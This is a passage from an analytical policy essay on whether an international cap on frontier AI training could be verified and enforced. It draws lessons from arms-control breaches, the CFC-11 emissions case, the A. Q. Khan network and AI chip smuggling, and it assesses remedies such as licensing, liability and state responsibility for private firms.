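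| Soviet germ weapons | All biological weapons | Suspicion after 4 years, a reliable account after 14 | An outbreak, then defectors | A large arsenal of doubtful political use | Private pressure |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Early-warning radars deep inland | A few years | Satellite | None; it never operated | Refusal to conclude a new treaty |
| Iraq, 1981–91 | Nuclear weapons and undeclared enrichment | About 9 years | Inspections after a lost war | Know-how, but no bomb | Dismantling under UN orders |
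| North Korea | Nuclear weapons and undeclared plutonium | Plutonium: months after inspections began; enrichment: several years | Laboratory analysis, intelligence | Nuclear weapons | A freeze, then sanctions and talks |
| 9M729 | Land-based missiles of medium range | About 5 years | American intelligence | About 100 missiles by 2019 | Complaints, then withdrawal |
| Syria after 2013 | All chemical weapons | Months for the first gaps, over 3 years for proof of sarin use | Inspectors, samples from attacks | Local military use and terror | Air strikes, loss of treaty rights |

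Only North Korea clearly changed the balance of power by cheating. Germany did so indirectly, because its secret designs and training sped up the military expansion it later carried out openly. The other countries gained little militarily, although Iraq might have acquired a nuclear bomb if it had not started a war by invading Kuwait. The value of the Soviet germ weapons is harder to judge, because nobody knows how they would have affected a war.

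The Soviet Union got away with its biological weapons programme mainly because it kept the programme secret. In the cases of Germany, North Korea and Syria, other governments knew enough to act but judged the consequences of an effective response too severe. The test of breakout speed fits the Korean case especially poorly, because the cheating was detected fourteen years before the first nuclear explosion. That was ample time for a response, but no response that Washington was willing to risk would have stopped the programme. Iklé's question of what happens after detection therefore mattered more in that case than better detection would have.

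### Agreements that states kept

The INF Treaty also provides the best example of compliance. Between 1988 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, about two-thirds of them Soviet. Each side declared how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors checked the declarations and watched crews blow up, burn or crush the missiles.

The United States and the Soviet Union also had to check that no new missiles replaced the banned ones. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The Votkinsk factory made a permitted long-range missile, part of which looked much like part of the banned SS-20. The Americans therefore measured what came out of the gate and X-rayed any container large enough to hold an SS-20. They didn't need to inspect the rest of the factory, so they could check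 compliance without learning most of its secrets.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, some years before Russia is thought to have started testing the 9M729 missile. Even if they had continued, inspectors at Votkinsk would not have seen the missile, because a different company developed it. Monitoring what leaves a site works only if everything of concern has to pass through it. Chip factories are probably the closest equivalent for an AI limit, but inspectors there would miss chips made before the agreement.

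Most interwar agreements to keep weapons out of particular territories also held. Burns and Urquidi found no evidence of breaches on the island of Spitsbergen, in the Åland Islands or along the Russian-Finnish frontier, although none of these places had resident inspectors. Greece and Turkey kept to a 1930 protocol that only required six months' notice before either built a new warship. Both wanted to avoid the cost of a naval race.

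Burns and Urquidi concluded that between the world wars, states mostly kept the arms agreements they had negotiated and broke those that victors had imposed on them. Inspection seemed to make little difference, but this is weak evidence against it, since victors sent inspectors where they already expected cheating. The finding about negotiated agreements did not hold in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union broke the convention on biological weapons that it had helped to write. The interwar record is still a warning about the MIRI draft's plan to compel outsiders to stop dangerous AI work, because states that had never agreed to the limit would have the same grievance as Germany, which had its limits imposed on it.

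### Withdrawing in the open

Some of the biggest buildups came after a state stopped pretending to comply. The German army had about 240,000 men in late 1934, and Hitler raised the target to 550,000 when he renounced the limits the following March. He had waited until a plebiscite returned the Saar region to Germany, because France might have occupied it if he had renounced the limits sooner. After renouncing them, he exaggerated German rearmament instead of hiding it. Japan gave two years' notice and left the Washington treaty at the end of 1936.

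Notice of withdrawal helps only if other governments can respond to it. Burns and Urquidi write that Roosevelt could not credibly threaten Japan with a naval race because American voters were so attached to disarmament that they had let the fleet fall below the size the treaty allowed. An AI limit could cause the same problem if the compliant party let its chips and research teams run down while its rival prepared to withdraw.

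Democracies also withdraw from arms control treaties. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences that the treaty forbade. It gave the six months' notice the treaty required, but Russia still lost a limit it valued.

### What the record leaves out

The most successful breaches may be missing from the record because nobody has discovered them. Several of the known ones were discovered through events inspectors could not have arranged, such as Pasechnik's defection and Iraq's defeat in Kuwait. Any average detection lag calculated from the eight cases would be too short because it would leave out breaches that are still hidden. The cases also make cheating look more common and more important than it is, because historians write more about Nazi rearmament than about a Greek-Turkish protocol that both sides kept.

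High rates of compliance can also be misleading, because states choose which treaties to sign and often choose ones that require little change. Downs and colleagues made this argument in reply to scholars who had found that states keep most treaties even though nobody does much to punish violations. They compare such states to a school orchestra that rehearses less and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces.

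States' compliance with agreements that barely constrain them is weak evidence of whether they would comply with one that required real sacrifices. For example, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, SALT I, froze the number of American and Soviet land-based long-range missile launchers in 1972, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

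Downs and colleagues define the depth of a treaty as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A state gains more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so deterring it takes a harsher punishment. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them. A 5 per cent cut is stable if a cheater faces two periods of retaliation. If the cut is larger than about 37 per cent, even permanent retaliation is not enough to prevent cheating.

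The INF Treaty was deeper than SALT, as was the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. But Downs and colleagues point out that the Soviet political system behind the earlier arms race was disappearing, so Soviet leaders may have wanted fewer weapons anyway. An AI cap of 10^24 FLOP would be far deeper than either treaty. If the largest training run would otherwise have used 10^27 FLOP, the cap would cut it by 99.9 per cent.

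Selection effects also weaken some of the evidence for pessimism. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so a state that planned to cheat could sign it at little risk. The same state might have refused a treaty that put foreign inspectors at its factory gates. The Soviet breach therefore shows what can happen under an unverified ban, but it is weak evidence of how many states would sign a closely inspected AI limit in bad faith.

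### Dodge and Hochberg's reading of this history

Dodge and Hochberg are right that other governments knew about German violations and lacked the will to stop them. The French dossier is stronger evidence of this than anything they cite. But their claim that the rule of law prevents cheating does not fit the German case. Much of the secret work took place under the Weimar Republic, a parliamentary democracy, even though the treaty's military limits were part of German law. Burns and Urquidi cite a historian who says the limits' legal status helped restrain the cheating, but it did not prevent it.

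Dodge and Hochberg also write that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" during the agreements with the Soviet Union. The two overweight carriers do not directly refute this, since they date from an earlier period and involved a disputed clause, but they do show that an American government could stretch a treaty when its navy wanted bigger ships.

The germ weapons programme and the Krasnoyarsk radar solidly support their description of the Soviet compliance record as "extremely poor", but that description leaves out the 1,846 missiles that the Soviet Union destroyed under the INF Treaty. The germ weapons programme also supports their complaint that a violator goes on learning about banned weapons while the compliant party does not. But the United States had given up germ weapons more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological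 Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, so the treaty was not what stopped American work on them.

The record supports Dodge and Hochberg's distrust of promises more than their advice to reject all limits. Britain and France failed in the 1930s because they were unwilling to enforce an agreement they could see being broken. The export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer would fail in the same way if governments knew about smuggling and did nothing.

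### How closely the cases resemble AI

None of these programmes moved as fast as a large covert AI project might. Germany took about 18 months to triple its army after Hitler decided to do so in late 1933, and North Korea carried out its first test 14 years after its cheating was discovered. 500,000 hidden chips would complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 58 days, which is less time than Britain took to give France any real answer about its dossier. Iraq's plan to make a bomb from reactor fuel within months comes closest to that speed.

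A very large data centre would be about as visible as the Krasnoyarsk radar, which a satellite found before it was finished. But Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a cheater could hide one by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water or placing it inside a power plant. A small AI project would be harder to detect, more like one of Biopreparat's laboratories.

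Biopreparat also suggests that a large staff can keep a secret for years. Wright reports that it employed several thousand scientists and technicians. If there were 3,000 of them and only one gave the West a full account in 14 years, the chance of exposure was about one in 42,000 per person per year, roughly 200 times lower than the 0.5 per cent assumed in the earlier calculations for AI projects. At that rate, a project with 500 people would have about a 1 per cent chance of exposure in a year. The true rate for an AI project would probably be higher, because the Soviet Union was unusually closed and this case is famous because the secret lasted. Even so, a treaty that relied on whistleblowers would be much weaker against a state that could control its staff so well.

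The German and Soviet biological cases are also the most like AI because the technologies involved had civilian uses. German officers learned to fly through private clubs, and the chemical industry could have switched quickly to making poison gas. An Allied general who helped oversee the inspections admitted in 1924 that Germany could turn its converted factories back to arms production in wartime. The warships, radar and 9M729 missile had few or no civilian uses, so a breach was easier to recognise once someone had seen it.

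A submarine prototype saved German engineers some work on the next submarine, but an AI model can also help design its successor. A covert AI project may therefore gain more from a few hidden months than any of the arms programmes in this section did.

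## Governments that cannot bind their own firms and citizens

In all eight historical cases, a government or its armed forces chose to break the rules. But private companies build most frontier AI, so an AI limit could also fail because a company trained a forbidden model against its government's wishes. Political scientists call this involuntary defection.

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes negotiators as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home who have to approve the deal or carry it out. A government defects voluntarily when it could keep its promise but gains by breaking it, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and involuntarily when it cannot deliver what it promised. In the 1960s, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of calculating customs duties, but Congress did not approve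 the change. Most of Putnam's examples involve legislatures, but his account also covers any other group whose cooperation a deal needs, such as trade unions that resist an austerity programme. AI companies would be such a group under a limit on AI development.

The lawyers Chayes and Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They attribute much non-compliance to vague wording, weak capacity and the time that large social and economic changes take. Capacity matters most when a treaty is about private behaviour. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only states test them. But a government that wants to cut sulphur dioxide needs laws, inspectors and money to change what power stations and drivers do.

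An AI limit would resemble the sulphur treaty more than the test ban. Parts of it would also be vague, since nobody has a good working definition of restricted research, and a company could break a vague rule in good faith. But weak capacity and unclear rules do not explain every failure. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on European air pollution was clearly worded and gave its parties enough time, yet states with more political capacity complied no better than others.

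### What a private breach changes

Involuntary defection strengthens the realist objection because a rival government's good faith is no longer enough to prevent cheating. In the earlier example with *S* = −10 and a detection lag of six periods, a state could accept up to about a 28 per cent chance of cheating. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival government will cheat and a separate 25 per cent chance that one of the rival's companies will. The total of 35 per cent is too high, even though the state mostly trusts the rival government.

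That calculation assumes that a company's breach does as much harm as a state's, which is unlikely. Many companies could afford to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP, since a thousand H100s, worth about $30 million, could complete a run of that size in 29 days, but the same chips would need 79 years for a run of 10^27 FLOP. If a private breach did only as much harm as cheating on the trade deal considered earlier (*S* = 0), joining would be worthwhile despite the 35 per cent risk.

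An honest host government also shortens the response. In the opening example, inspectors took nine months to find a breach and the response took another six, which was too slow if breakout took a year. If the host government's own police could close the site within a week of its discovery, the breach would end almost three months before breakout, with no need for sanctions or air strikes.

It is hard to tell whether the host government is honest. Putnam points out that a negotiator may pass off a deliberate breach as an involuntary one. A government could set up a nominally private company, let it train the forbidden model, and claim ignorance when inspectors found it. Even a government that had known nothing could take over the finished model and keep it.

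### CFC-11 from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, banned production of the gas CFC-11 worldwide from 2010. Manufacturers had used it to make insulating foam. Countries reported that production had stopped, but by 2013 the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed, although it should have sped up.

In its *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), NOAA, the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency, explains how scientists traced the gas. Two monitoring networks measured CFC-11 at 13 remote sites around the world, and researchers calculated the emissions that would account for the readings. Stations in eastern Asia also detected plumes of polluted air, which researchers used wind data to trace mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China had roughly doubled, from about 7,000 tonnes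 a year in 2008–12 to 15,000 in 2014–17. This rise was about half of the global increase.

Scientists announced the unexpected CFC-11 emissions in 2018, about five years after they began. That July, *Blowing It* (2018), a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, presented evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces and called the use of CFC-11 in China's foam industry "widespread and pervasive". China's environment ministry ordered national inspections of foam makers (Reuters 2018). Inspectors checked 1,172 firms, closed two illegal producers in Liaoning and Henan, and seized 29.9 tons of the gas, according to the trade publication Cooling Post.

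That seizure equalled about 0.4 per cent of the yearly increase in emissions from eastern China. In 2019 the ministry said its campaign had found no large-scale use of CFC-11 in foam, China Daily reported. That finding is hard to reconcile with the atmospheric measurements unless the inspectors missed most of the producers or the producers had already stopped.

There is some evidence that they had stopped. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that emissions of related chemicals fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017–18. By 2019 CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year. Park, Prinn and Rigby think prompt reporting and action by Chinese industry and government may have prevented a substantial delay in the ozone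 layer's recovery.

The case looks like involuntary defection, since the firms had a commercial motive and Beijing had little to gain from the breach. What local officials knew is less clear. In the same years, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting air pollution and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials. Beijing may therefore have to rely on officials whose careers depend on local growth to keep its promises.

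Other countries responded mainly with publicity and pressure. The treaty's members met in Quito in November 2018 and prepared a declaration urging China to crack down, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*. EIA's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* called the treaty's enforcement "not fit-for-purpose". Even so, emissions fell sharply the next year. Pressure probably worked this well because Beijing had no strategic reason to protect the producers.

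Detection would be harder under an AI limit. CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it, but a training run leaves no such trace. Even with CFC-11, gaps in monitoring left scientists unable to say where the rest of the excess came from. Cheating on an AI limit would also have to be caught sooner, because a large covert project might need only months, while the ozone layer could withstand five years of illegal emissions.

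### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home and became the head of Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They used middlemen in Europe and Dubai and workshops in several countries, including Malaysia. The Malaysian manufacturer said it believed the precision parts it made were for the oil and gas industry.

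In October 2003 American and British intelligence led to the interception of a ship carrying some of these parts to Libya. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February and said his government had not authorised the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest until 2009 but did not let foreign investigators question him. In 2008 Khan withdrew his confession and said Pakistani security officials had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea. How much the army knew is still disputed.

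Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the sales did not break a promise under that treaty. But several of the governments whose companies and citizens supplied the network had joined. Iraq had earlier found suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where, Chayes and Chayes note, the will and ability to control such exports were presumably strongest.

The Khan case is a worse precedent for an AI limit than CFC-11. The network operated for about 15 years and helped at least one customer, North Korea, pursue a second route to a bomb. Pakistan blamed Khan alone, which let it avoid a full investigation and any serious penalty at a time when the United States needed its help in Afghanistan. A government that hosted a forbidden AI project could try the same defence, and a rival that needed its help might accept it.

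### Smuggled AI chips

American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing to a test of whether governments can make companies obey an AI limit. The United States introduced these unilateral controls in October 2022 and has tightened them several times. Chip smuggling is evidence of how well the United States and its partners control trade through their own territory. It is not evidence that Beijing breaks its promises, because China never agreed to the controls and selling the chips is legal there.

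Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways. First, they collected indictments and news reports about chips that had disappeared from legitimate supply chains, which added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this figure for false or overstated allegations and increased it for undetected smuggling. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sold, then added an allowance for chips that bypassed dealers. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The combined median is close to the higher one partly because averaging two lopsided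 distributions raises the median.

The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which the researchers assumed to be between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent. They based this assumption partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the alleged chips reached China, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply a total of 250,000, while 10 per cent would imply two million. The two methods also use some of the same cases, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation of the result.

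*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research organisation C4ADS, traced two routes for restricted chips. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of them, hidden inside larger contracts that went through companies without the usual credentials. Separately, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together the two routes account for about $15 million, enough for only about 500 H100s, so public records show how the trade works but capture very little of it.

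The third route may be much larger. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and Kondi found that its complicated ownership may have ties to China. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. This does not prove that the other 50,000 chips went to China, but it shows that comparing import records with the chips on site can reveal a gap that large. Inspectors would make the same comparison under an AI limit.

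American firms are part of the problem too. Prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that sent them to China. Dodge and Hochberg add that Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud after OpenAI nominally banned the region. The rule of law lets prosecutors punish such conduct, but it did not prevent it.

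Smugglers now have to deceive only the exporting country, but they would have to deceive both countries if both enforced an agreement. In 2024 reporters found more than 70 distributors selling restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces, and Kondi found some of the university purchases in Chinese government records. If possessing unregistered chips were a crime in China as well, dealers could not advertise them and universities could not put them in official contracts. Chinese inspectors could also trace each chip from the buyer's end, which American officials cannot do.

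This would help only if Beijing meant to enforce the rules. If it did not, the dealers could keep supplying a covert project, and the treaty would have given the United States a false sense of security. Smuggled chips would also become more valuable once companies could no longer buy unlimited numbers legally. Export controls therefore roughly show what happens when one side enforces a rule and the other has no reason to, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if both tried.

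### Whether open societies comply better

Dodge and Hochberg claim that the rule of law makes Americans obey treaties while China cheats. Their claim involves both a government's ability to control its firms and outsiders' ability to discover that the government itself is cheating, and these can work against each other.

China has some advantages in controlling its large companies. The Communist Party has committees inside many of them, and in 2020 regulators halted the record share sale of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. American companies can challenge regulators in court, although they often comply first. According to Dodge and Hochberg, a letter from the Commerce Department in June 2026 was enough to make Anthropic withdraw its most recent models from public release. Either government could probably stop a leading AI company that it knew was breaking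 a cap. Smaller firms are a greater problem for both, as illegal production of CFC-11 showed in China and chip smuggling has shown in the United States.

Openness gives the United States an advantage as a treaty partner. Much of what anyone knows about chip smuggling comes from American indictments and newspapers, which Chinese officials can also read. An American employee who discovers a covert project can contact a journalist, a member of Congress or a lawyer, while a Chinese employee has far fewer options and faces much greater danger. The secrecy of the Soviet germ weapons programme suggests how well such pressure can keep people quiet. Yet outsiders can still learn some things about closed countries, as campaigners did when they gathered evidence from foam makers across China.

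American secrecy can also be effective. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most members of Congress did not know what it was for. Employees of a classified AI project could go to prison for revealing it. *AI 2040* says an American covert project could probably divert about the same share of the world's AI computing power as a Chinese one, though it examines the American case less closely. It also says that both governments might choose not to try.

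The rule of law does not guarantee that the United States will keep its treaties either. Chayes and Chayes doubt that democracies are more law-abiding and cite a 1972 case, *Diggs v. Shultz*. Congress had allowed chrome imports from Southern Rhodesia despite a United Nations embargo that bound the United States. A federal appeals court declined to intervene, holding that Congress could denounce treaties if it saw fit.

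American officials have also tested the limits of arms agreements. After signing SALT I, which forbade deliberate concealment from the other side's satellites, the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while crews worked on them. In the 1980s the Reagan administration used detailed internal rules to keep its missile defence tests within the ABM Treaty. Chayes and Chayes think officials applied the rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, so the Soviets could not check them, and the United States would probably not have accepted a similar assurance from the Soviets.

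Beijing has reasons to doubt American promises. In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, to which China was also a party, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Chinese officials also complain that American arms sales to Taiwan violate a 1982 joint communiqué, in which Washington said it intended to reduce them gradually. American officials reply that the reduction depended on China approaching Taiwan peacefully, and a 1979 American law calls for the United States to supply the island with defensive arms. From Beijing's point of view, an American president may be unable to bind Congress, his successor or both.

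Putnam describes a similar worry among allies. In the mid-1980s, West German officials feared that the Reagan administration could not cut the budget deficit as promised, however sincere the president was. An AI limit that depended on one president's signature would raise the same doubt.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Dodge and Hochberg's. A long, secret, deliberate breach would probably be harder to sustain in the United States than in China. The United States may be more likely to abandon an agreement openly after an election, or to fail to pass the laws the agreement requires. China's government can change its companies' behaviour quickly once it decides to, but outsiders have more trouble finding out what it has decided.

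### Making governments answer for their firms

The simplest remedy is to reduce the number of people a government has to watch. Each party could require a licence to own more than a small number of AI chips or to carry out a large training run. Licensed companies would have to admit auditors, keep records of their chips and protect employees who report violations. Licences would be useful mainly because governments could revoke them, and an AI developer that could no longer buy chips would soon be out of business.

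Legal liability can make a breach unprofitable even when detection is poor. If a forbidden model would earn a company $100 million and the company has a 25 per cent chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $400 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the profit. A small company could not pay that much, so the law would also need to make executives personally liable. Fines would not deter a company that expected its model to be worth far more than any court could take, or one that was secretly working for its government.

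For chips, Kondi recommends meaningful checks on buyers after a sale, ongoing coordination between American officials and their regional partners, and a permanent compliance duty for private companies. Today a dealer can pass the checks at purchase and resell the chips a month later. Regular counts at the buyer's site would cut the time it takes to detect a resale from years to the interval between counts.

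Some countries would need help enforcing an AI limit. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries without the necessary expertise. The treaty's members responded with technical assistance and agreed to help pay for compliance. Countries that agree to an AI limit could similarly pay for customs officers and inspectors in the countries that smugglers use for transit. Downs and colleagues object that help of this kind has worked mostly where states had little to gain from a violation. Paying for inspectors would not stop a government that wants the forbidden model, though it would help one that wants to comply but lacks them.

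The treaty would also have to say when a private breach counts as the state's own. Under ordinary international law, a state is generally not responsible for what private people do unless they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, though it may be responsible for failing to prevent harm. In 1986, for example, the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Nicaraguan Contras, whom it had financed, trained and armed, because it did not have effective control over the operations in which the abuses occurred. If an AI limit used the same test, a government could finance a covert private project and stay within the law.

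The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its private companies' activities in space and requires the state to authorise and supervise them. An AI limit could apply the same rule to large training runs, including those a country's companies carry out abroad. Governments would then have a reason to look for breaches at home, since ignorance would be no excuse. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, which followed the exposure of the Khan network in 2004, also requires every state to outlaw private trafficking in weapons of mass destruction, though enforcement has been uneven.

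Strict responsibility would sometimes penalise governments for breaches they had tried to prevent. A deadline for responding would soften this. A government that learned of a private breach might have a week to close the site, admit inspectors and hand over the model for destruction. The other parties would treat the breach as an accident if the government complied, and as the government's own breach if it refused.

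A government's response to such a deadline would help show whether it ordered the breach. Suppose the other side at first sees a 50 per cent chance that the government is guilty, and that an innocent government would meet the deadline 90 per cent of the time and a guilty one 30 per cent. The chance of guilt then rises to about 88 per cent if the government misses the deadline and falls to 25 per cent if it meets it. A guilty government could still give up one small site to protect a larger one, so the leniency should shrink with each new "accident", and inspectors should have the right to trace where a closed site's chips, money and staff came from.
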